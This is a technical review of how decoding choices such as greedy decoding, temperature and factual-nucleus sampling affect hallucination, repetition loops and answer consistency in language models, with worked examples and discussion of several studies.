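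The measure can also miss false statements. After a prompt about the film *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, greedy decoding repeatedly produced the claim that "the film was shot in the town of Endora, Iowa". Endora is the fictional town where the story takes place, so an article about the film would contain both place names and the claim would pass. Text copied from the prompt also passes, since the prompt's names are normally in the article.

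Lee and colleagues checked the measure on 200 continuations. Its correlation was −0.77 with one expert's judgement of whether the text was factual, but only −0.46 with the majority verdict of three annotators. A stricter score, the share of continuations that a Wikipedia sentence directly supports, agreed slightly better with both and showed a bigger difference between greedy decoding and top-p. At 530 billion parameters, the score was 31.9% for greedy decoding and 11.8% for top-p.

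Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so its remaining errors must come from the model's own probabilities. Lee and colleagues described two kinds of error in the largest model. It mixed up the names of similar people, for example crediting the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who also writes popular novels for a similar audience. It also made up facts, such as that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister.

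### Is randomness worse late in a sentence?

That sentence about Witwer led Lee and colleagues to hypothesize that randomness harms facts more towards the end of a sentence than at the beginning. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false, because they don't yet claim anything. At the start of a sentence, many continuations can still lead to a true statement, and each further word leaves fewer.

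Delayed beam search fits the same idea, because it confines the randomness to the first $L$ tokens of each sentence. The best setting was $L=1$, with the first token drawn from the 100 most probable. Massarelli and colleagues found, in a test on the smallest model, that longer random openings reduced the number of new supported sentences towards the level of ordinary top-k. This doesn't show that randomness is worse later in a sentence than at the start, since a longer random opening also adds randomness overall.

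Factual-nucleus sampling, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, reduces the randomness gradually. It is top-p sampling with a threshold that depends on the token's position $t$ in the sentence:

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\times\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

The threshold starts at $p$, shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ with each token, and never falls below the floor $\omega$. After a full stop, it returns to $p$.

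With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third. By the eleventh token it has fallen to 0.314. The formula would give 0.282 for the twelfth, so the floor of 0.3 applies from there until the sentence ends.

Suppose that the model has to choose between three names, and gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of an error then depends on where in the sentence the name comes:

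| Position of the name | Threshold | Names kept | Chance of a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.90 | 3 | 50% |
| Token 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 50% |
| Token 3 | 0.73 | 2 | 37.5% |
| Token 6 | 0.53 | 2 | 37.5% |
| Token 7 | 0.48 | 1 | 0% |
| Token 12 and later | 0.30 | 1 | 0% |

In this example, the method behaves like greedy decoding from the seventh token on. It would do so even if the most probable name were wrong, so it can't correct the mix-ups and inventions that greedy decoding produces.

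The main test used the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added the parts of the method one at a time. The results below are again for true prompts, and every version that reduces the threshold uses $p=\lambda=0.9$.

| Method | Entity error | Diversity | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Falling threshold, no reset | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
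| With reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With a floor of 0.3, factual-nucleus sampling had an error rate within about two points of greedy decoding's, and far fewer of its texts ended in repetition. A floor of 0.7 kept half of the improvement over ordinary top-p and nearly eliminated the repetition.

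The diversity score makes greedy decoding look worse than it is. It measures the share of four-token sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt. Greedy decoding writes the same text ten times, so it can't score much above 0.1 even if that text never repeats a phrase. The elevenfold gain in diversity that Lee and colleagues reported over greedy decoding therefore largely reflects variety between answers. For someone who needs only one answer, the repetition column is more useful.

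The table also provides little evidence about whether resetting the threshold is safe. According to *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's code checks the facts in only the first sentence of each continuation. The reset takes effect from the second sentence on, so it could hardly have changed the entity error. Its effect did appear in the repetition score, as expected.

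A lower average threshold would reduce errors no matter where in the sentence the threshold fell. With a floor of 0.3, the threshold in factual-nucleus sampling averages about 0.44 over a 20-token sentence, so the fair comparison is with ordinary top-p at around 0.44 rather than 0.9. Lee and colleagues compared factual-nucleus sampling with top-p at thresholds down to 0.3, and it made fewer entity errors for the same diversity. Chang and colleagues found a smaller advantage with a different model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, where it beat top-p only among the low-diversity settings.

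These comparisons support the method more than the explanation behind it. Neither study tested the explanation directly by reversing the schedule, with little randomness at the start of each sentence and more at the end.

Lee and colleagues also applied the idea to training, by having the model learn only from the second half of each sentence in Wikipedia. This made no difference on its own, but it helped to put the article's title before every sentence, so that the model could tell whom "he" or "she" referred to. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with top-p at 0.9, adding titles cut the entity error from 52.4% to 34.4%, and training on second halves as well brought it to 31.6%. The same combination cut the largest model's error from 33.3% to 18.3%. For both models, this training reduced the error more than removing the randomness with greedy decoding did.

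### When the fact comes first

Many sentences open with a date, a place or a name. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the retrained 530-billion-parameter model, using factual-nucleus sampling, began a sentence about Michael Jordan with "In March 1993, Jordan announced his retirement". He announced it in October 1993. The next sentence placed his father's death three months before the announcement, which fits October, and the one after that correctly dated the death to July. With the settings above, the threshold would still have been 0.81 when the model generated the month. "March" may have been an unlucky draw, or the model may have given it the highest probability of any month. We can't tell which from the text alone.

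The hypothesis partly accounts for such cases. "In March 1993, Jordan" is not yet false, and could have continued with a game he played that month. A wrong date at the start of a sentence does less harm if the model can still complete the sentence truthfully. That requires some freedom over what the sentence is about, which the model lacks if the previous sentences have already led up to the retirement and only the date is left to decide.

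Direct questions leave even less room for random choices. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the answer begins with the city's name, the first token determines the whole claim. Factual-nucleus sampling would sample that token with the highest threshold in the sentence, and delayed beam search would draw it from the 100 most probable tokens. In the three-name example, neither method would lower the 50% risk of error. Both studies had models continue statements, where this problem is less common than in a chatbot's short answers.

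The method also treats a full stop as the sign that a new sentence is starting. Taken literally, that rule would restore full randomness after "Dr." or the initials in "J. K. Rowling", just before a surname. Chang and colleagues note that this assumption may fail in other languages and in code.

A word's position in a sentence is a rough guide to how much of the claim is already fixed. Position is easy to calculate and probably works for encyclopedic prose that introduces a subject and then describes it. Other methods set the randomness by the model's uncertainty rather than by position.

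### Does greedy decoding still cause loops?

None of the models in these two studies had the post-training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and repetition has since become less of a problem for many chat models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. But all nine open reasoning models it tested on competition mathematics looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the 32-billion-parameter model that had supplied its training examples looped in 4%.

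Raising the temperature largely stopped the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger one. Pipis and colleagues consider temperature a stopgap because it helps a model leave a loop without teaching it the step it failed to find. Repetition also affects how researchers measure factuality. *VeriFact* (2025) used a temperature of 1 for every response in its long-form benchmark because greedy decoding made some models repeat themselves.

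Sampling doesn't maintain quality in long texts either. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced ten open models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction. At a temperature of 1, an AI judge's quality scores fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every cut-off rule.

Developers can also target repetition directly. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) lowered a token's score only if it would extend a sequence that had already appeared, and lowered it more for longer sequences. This roughly halved the rate of repetition in two models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics, whereas blocking repeated sequences outright lowered its accuracy on both by at least ten percentage points.

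Near-copies like those about Princess Margaret still occur. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), a stronger version of this penalty led a Qwen model to produce more outputs with mostly near-identical lines but no exact loop (12.2%, up from 8.9%). Repetitive outputs still fell overall, from 21.1% to 14.4%. A developer who samples only to avoid loops may therefore do better with a low temperature and a selective penalty, although these experiments did not check the facts in long texts.

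## Do current models hallucinate less at temperature zero?

In the few studies that have varied the temperature, setting it to zero made little difference to how often recent models hallucinated. With GPT-2 and other older models, greedy decoding was clearly more accurate than sampling. That advantage has mostly disappeared, probably because post-training concentrates so much probability on one token that sampling usually picks the same token as greedy decoding. Recent models still make many errors at temperature zero, and some get stuck in endless loops.

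### Thirty-five models and invented documents

JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI published the largest of these studies, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, in March 2026. Roig tested 35 open models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and ran each set-up eight times per temperature. The models answered questions about collections of documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

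Roig filled a database with invented facts, and a program then wrote the documents from templates. Because every correct answer was already known, software could score the responses without a human or AI judge. Some questions asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. If a model gave a specific answer to one of these questions, it had fabricated that answer.

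Counting each combination of model, document length and hardware separately gives 90 configurations. The table shows how often temperature zero had the best score.

| Measure | Temperature zero best | One of the three higher temperatures best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Questions about a single document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Questions that combine several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
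| Fewest fabricated answers | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes from figures like those in the last row that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models. The figures don't support this, because they compare temperature zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would come first about 25% of the time. Temperature zero came first 47% of the time, and the other three averaged about 18%.

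However, 25% is probably too low a benchmark. Eight greedy runs give nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little noise, while averaging eight sampled runs removes much more. The noisier average is more likely to come out best or worst. If the eight greedy runs were identical and temperature had no real effect, temperature zero would come first about 39% of the time by chance. Greedy runs differ slightly in practice, so the right benchmark is between 25% and 39%. The 90 configurations also reuse the same 35 models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would. Allowing for both problems, the 60% for overall accuracy is decent evidence in favour of temperature zero, but the 47% for fabrication could be chance.

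The differences between temperatures were small. With the shortest documents, a typical model's overall accuracy varied by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperature, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate on one set of machines rose from 6.4% at temperature zero to 8.4% at 0.7. This rise may not be due to sampling, because Qwen3 235B's rate differed by a similar amount between two servers of the same type, 21.6% on one and 24.0% on the other, both at temperature zero.

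Roig tested no commercial models and no temperatures above 1. All the documents were in English and came from templates, so they were probably more uniform than a real company's files.

### Commercial models

Fan and colleagues tested two models at different temperatures on HalluHard, their set of multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside the programming questions, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an AI judge searched the web to check that the source existed and supported the claim. For programming, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist. The table gives the models' average hallucination rates when they had no web search.

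| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | not tested | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |

The results for individual subjects moved in both directions. Claude's rate rose from 44.8% to 46.1% on legal questions and fell from 84.0% to 82.2% on research questions. Sampling has many chances to pick a wrong token in long answers full of specific citations, so a large effect should have shown up here. A difference of about one percentage point could be too small to detect above the noise.

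Temperature matters even less when the answer is short and the prompt contains the source. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.3% at temperature 0, 98.2% at 1 and 98.1% at 1.5. At temperature 2, about 7% of its outputs were not in the required format, but the rest were as accurate as those at lower temperatures.

In a test in *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. Without safeguards, an automatic detector found 62 hallucinations at temperature zero and 45 at temperature 1. With safeguards, it found 3 at temperature zero and 6 at temperature 1. The reported averages imply only 25 documents per setting, and the counts varied so much between documents that neither difference is strong evidence that temperature had an effect.

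These results seem to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that summaries of scientific papers contained far fewer overbroad conclusions at temperature zero than at 0.7. Even a model that has all the facts right may assign similar probabilities to "patients improved" and "patients improve" when writing a summary, and temperature has the most influence when probabilities are close. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

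### How post-training makes sampling safer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, giving one a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30, and the more probable answer is right for 70% of the questions. Greedy decoding gets 30% of the questions wrong, and unrestricted sampling gets 42% wrong.

Now suppose that post-training raises the top probability to 0.98 without changing which answer is on top:

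| Probabilities | Greedy | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 30% wrong | 42% wrong | 46% wrong |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 30% wrong | 31% wrong | 35% wrong |

Greedy decoding gives the same answers as before, but sampling at a temperature of 1 is now almost as accurate. Post-training has had the same effect here as sampling the original model at a temperature of about 0.22. The model has learned nothing new, and it is now badly calibrated, since it assigns a probability of 0.98 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. A model's hallucination rate can therefore be flat across temperatures because it repeats the same mistakes at each one, not because it is reliable.

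Several researchers have measured this concentration. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a quantity that they call the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It comes from the entropy $H$ of the model's whole output, averaged over its $N$ tokens:

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

The branching factor would be 20 if every step had twenty equally likely tokens, and about 1.5 if the probabilities at every step were 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, like those of the three Australian cities in the first section.

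Yang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training, and found that post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value. At the start of an answer, it could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. In both cases, the branching factor also tended to fall as the text went on, because each token narrows what can follow.

In one series of models, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. Training on people's preferences between responses lowered it only a little further, to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, however, preference training had the larger effect.

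A few words may be enough to start this narrowing. When a Llama model without post-training was uncertain, Yang and colleagues had a smaller post-trained model supply one word before the larger model continued. Most of these insertions came early in the response, and they reduced the branching factor considerably. This suggests that post-training works partly by steering a model towards predictable kinds of text it could already write, such as the standard opening of a helpful answer.

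The same researchers used multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to test how much accuracy depends on the sampling settings. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, before post-training | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, after | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 63.0% | 50.5% |

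After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter model lost 2.6 points instead of 14.5. The smaller model still lost 12.5 points, a fifth of its score, so the researchers' summary that post-trained models typically vary by less than 10% understates the variation in small ones. The test didn't include temperature zero, and it measured correct reasoning rather than hallucination.

An older chat model showed the same pattern with facts. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The average entropy of the next token fell from 1.05 in the base model to 0.27 in the chat version on school mathematics, and from 2.37 to 0.52 on news writing. The base model solved 13.9% of the mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 9.1% with top-k sampling, while the chat version solved 24.8% and 24.4%.

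Shi and colleagues also measured what share of the facts in the chat model's answers were correct. It was 44.7% with greedy decoding, 44.8% with top-p and 47.8% with beam search. They conclude that methods without randomness tend to hallucinate less, but greedy decoding, which has no randomness, did no better than top-p. The advantage came from beam search and several more elaborate methods. They also chose the best settings for each method separately, which may have helped sampling, since greedy decoding has no settings to tune.

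In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) found that the effect of temperature on story plots depended on the stage of post-training. They had three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write stories from the same prompts. An automatic judge saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the judge picked the same model's other story 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at a temperature of 1, so the plots were noticeably more varied at the higher temperature. After preference training, temperature made hardly any difference. Changing top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any version.

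The judge agreed with human annotators 77% of the time, so it could have missed small changes. Similar plots are also only indirect evidence that a model would repeat facts. But if raising the temperature to 1 doesn't make a model tell a different story, it is unlikely to change many of the names and dates that the model gives with high probability.

### Why the most probable token can be wrong

The most probable token isn't necessarily the start of the most probable answer. For example, a model might give the correct answer a total probability of 0.6, split equally over three wordings that start with different tokens. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, all on one first token, and ten other wrong tokens have 0.01 each. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer, because its first token has a probability of 0.3 and the first token of each correct wording has only 0.2.

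| Temperature | Correct answer, any wording | Main wrong answer | Other wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 19% | 35% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removes the stray tokens, but it also makes the model always wrong, when before it was usually right. A decoder that added the probabilities of the three wordings of the correct answer before choosing would always be right.

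Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for such cases in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 3,000 short factual questions and used greedy decoding. For each question, they collected the set $S_c$ of tokens that could begin an accepted wording of the correct answer $c$, and added up their probabilities at the point where the model gave its answer:

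$$P_{\text{mass}}(c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}P(v)$$

In one real example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens could begin that answer: "Saint", with a probability of 0.244, "C", with 0.131, and "St", with 0.115. Together they had 0.49, but the model chose "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", which had 0.312.

The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model gave the correct answer a total probability of at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest post-trained models and 47% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's subtitle says larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer", which is a stronger claim than most of these cases support.

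In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the model picked a token that could begin the correct answer and then went wrong. For example, it wrote "Adam Lambert" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model gave Adam Smith a high probability, since both names begin with that token. The scoring also counted a response as a hallucination if it contained none of the listed wordings, so a correct answer in an unlisted wording could be counted as a commitment failure.

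In the clearer cases, the first token was already wrong. These cases made up 170 of Llama 3.1 70B's 1,659 wrong answers (10%) and 6% of Qwen2.5 72B's.

In large post-trained models, even these cases usually don't involve a correct answer split between wordings, as in the Saint Basil's example. In Llama 3.1 70B, nearly all of the correct answer's probability was on one wording, but the wrong token had more. Splitting between wordings was mainly a problem in small models and in models without post-training. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.33 in the smallest post-trained Llama to 0.49 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 at every size without post-training. Post-training seems to make models put more probability on their top token in general, including when that token is wrong.

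Yeom and colleagues did not test sampling, but their averages allow a rough estimate of its effect. In the 170 clear failures, the correct answer had a total probability of about a third on average, so sampling at a temperature of 1 would start on the right answer in about 57 of them. But if sampling made the model get just 5% of the 1,341 questions it had answered correctly with greedy decoding wrong, it would lose 67 correct answers and do worse overall. Commitment failures are therefore a reason to expect errors at temperature zero, but they don't by themselves justify raising the temperature.

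### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Many errors occur simply because the model never learned the fact. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala explain in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* why training leaves such gaps even when the data contain no mistakes. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from other facts.

Kalai and Vempala's proof builds on a statistical result associated with Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would concern birthdays that the data don't contain. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for facts outside its training data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true birthdays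 from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so most of the unseen birthdays the model generates will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least about the share that appears once, minus an allowance for poor calibration.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of error. They compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is correct. Apart from some correction terms, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false birthdays.

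Both proofs are about text drawn from a model's own probabilities, as in unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding changes those probabilities, so the proofs do not strictly apply to it. But greedy decoding still can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as the obscure painter's birthplace in the second section.

The decoding method can, however, affect whether a model outputs "I don't know". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the token that begins a refusal, and the twelve months share the remaining 0.70 equally, at about 0.06 each. Greedy decoding refuses every time, while sampling produces a made-up date 70% of the time. If the refusal has a probability of only 0.03, greedy decoding produces a made-up date every time and sampling does so 97% of the time. So temperature zero can reduce or increase fabrication, depending on how probable the refusal is. This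 may partly explain why Roig found no consistent pattern.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models keeps that probability low. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers who select models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

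Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, a guess with a probability $c$ of being right is worth on average

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing has a positive expected score only for a model that is right more than 90% of the time.

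Differences between models in Roig's study suggest that training has a large influence on refusals. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts in the shortest documents, with best scores of 91% and 90%. But when the requested information didn't exist, GLM made up an answer 3.4% of the time at its best setting, and Llama 49.5% of the time. No temperature change in the study came close to closing that gap.

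### Loops at temperature zero

Temperature had a much clearer effect on whether the models stopped writing. Roig counted the responses that ran into the maximum length, which usually means that the model was repeating itself. These are four of the worst affected configurations:

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
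| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Most models had almost no such failures with 32,000 tokens of documents, so the problem mainly affects long inputs. A temperature of 0.4 helped only a little. An endless response is easy to notice, unlike a wrong date, and software can cut it off and try again.

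Reasoning models are also prone to loops, because their long working gives them many chances to repeat a step. In tests on competition mathematics, Pipis and colleagues found that looping was more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, their 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker model looped in 13% of its attempts at the easiest problems and 51% at the hardest.

They explain some of the loops with the same arithmetic as the split answer. Suppose that the training examples continue with a useful new step 70% of the time and restate something known 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the useful one, it divides the probability between them. With $p$ for the probability of restating, each possible step gets

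$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each of the five steps has probability 0.14 and restating has 0.3, so greedy decoding restates, faces the same choice and restates again. Sampling would try one of the five steps 70% of the time, but only one in five of those attempts would pick the useful step. This fits the finding that small models still wrote unnecessarily long solutions at higher temperatures.

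Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in small models that they trained to find paths through a network of points. They found similar behaviour in individual solutions by OpenThinker, but did not show how many real loops the mechanism accounts for.

### What vendors recommend and allow

Loops are a common reason for advising against greedy decoding. According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, for example on the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In guidance quoted by Fan and colleagues, Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", especially on difficult mathematics and reasoning.

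Users can no longer set the temperature on some models from other vendors. Fan and colleagues had to use the default for every GPT model in HalluHard because OpenAI did not let them change it. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, and Kimi K2.6 has a fixed temperature (see the first section).

The question has also become harder to study, because researchers can't compare temperatures on a model that accepts only one. The HalluHard comparison covers just two models, both from late 2025. Google's advice is about reasoning and loops and doesn't mention factual accuracy, so it isn't evidence that a temperature of 1 produces fewer false statements.

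## Do repeated answers to the same question mean the same thing?

Large post-trained models usually give answers with the same meaning when asked the same question repeatedly, even at a temperature of 1. Small models do so less often, especially without post-training, and lowering the temperature makes their answers agree more. But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true, because large models also repeat most of their mistakes.

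### Wording, meaning and correctness

Two answers can match in wording, in meaning, in both or in neither, and none of this settles whether they are correct:

| Two answers | Same wording? | Same meaning? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" | No | Yes | Both |
| "Sydney" and "Sydney" | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| "15 December 2022" and "15 December 2021" | Nearly | No | One at most |
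| "12 jurors" and "6 jurors" | Nearly | No | Both, in different places |

The last two rows adapt examples from *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). One of its test questions asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that varies its answer to this question is inconsistent but not necessarily wrong.

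### How researchers compare meanings

The cheapest method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $a$ and $b$ align:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two text vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. But two texts about the same thing can score high even when they disagree. Changing a year in a long paragraph barely changes its vector, even though the year may be the only fact the reader wanted.

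Embeddings can also mislead when the text is very random. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no set topic. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary Phi-4 used about 36-fold, but the average distance between separate conversations (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This is probably because text at a temperature of 2 is mostly nonsense, and embedding models give similar embeddings to different jumbles of words.

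*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used a stricter test, two-way entailment, which treats two answers as equivalent only if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other, given the question. "15 December 2022" and "15 December 2021" fail this test. So do "Canberra" and "Canberra, which became the capital in 1927", because the second answer implies the first but not vice versa. Long answers nearly always differ in some such detail, so the test works best on short answers or on single claims taken from longer ones.

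Either comparison can sort answers into clusters by meaning. Pawar and colleagues went through the answers in order and put each one into the first cluster whose original member was similar enough, using a cosine similarity threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. If no cluster matched, the answer started a new one.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed further in 2024, measures how widely the answers spread over these clusters. In the version that Pawar and colleagues used, $N$ answers fall into $K$ clusters, and $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in cluster $k$:

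$$SE=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k\log \hat p_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

Suppose that a model answers a question ten times, and seven answers say Canberra in various wordings, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. An entropy of 0.80 nats is about what 2.2 equally common meanings would give, since $e^{0.80}\approx 2.2$. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different one.

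The ordinary entropy of the tokens would also count the difference between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as uncertainty. Semantic entropy ignores this difference because it first clusters answers by meaning. But a meaning with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer is absent from about 60% of ten-answer samples, so a semantic entropy of zero doesn't show that the model would never produce an answer with a different meaning.

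### How temperature changes agreement

If a model gives its possible answers probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the chance that two independent answers agree is $\sum_i p_i^2$. For the three cities in the first section, this chance is 99% at a temperature of 0.5, 82% at 1 and 51% at 2. Temperature should therefore affect agreement a lot when the probabilities are spread out, but little when one answer has nearly all the probability.

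*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently models answer the same question on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could compare answers without judging their meaning. A model counted as consistent on a question if it chose the same letter at least nine times.

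| Model | T | Consistent | Consistent and wrong | Correct, of consistent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 0.3 | 53% | 10% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, before post-training | 1 | 11% | 1% | 94% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.3 | 79% | 22% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 1 | 50% | 7% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 18% | 81% | 80.5% |
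| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 94% | 16% | 83% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 15% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 87% | 10% | 88% | 82.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the small post-trained model's consistency by 29 points but its accuracy by only 3. The model became inconsistent mostly on questions where it had no firm answer. Llama 3.3 70B's results barely changed, as one would expect if post-training and size concentrate the probability on one option.

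Consistent answers were also more likely to be correct at the higher temperature. When the small post-trained model gave the same letter at least nine times in ten, it was right 73% of the time at temperature 0.3 and 86% at temperature 1. For the two large models, the difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points. An answer that stays the same despite more randomness probably had a higher probability to begin with.

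Free-text answers show a weaker version of the same pattern. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and measured the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, this share fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. It generally fell on the other datasets too, but not steadily. On the ambiguous questions, which include the one about juries, it was highest at a temperature of 0.5.

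*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a reasoning task in which models read a network of people who trust one another to different degrees and worked out how far one person should trust another. Each model did the task five times at each temperature, and a question counted as inconsistent if any of the five outputs differed. This measure is strict. If each output had an independent 5% chance of differing from the usual one, 23% of the questions would count as inconsistent.

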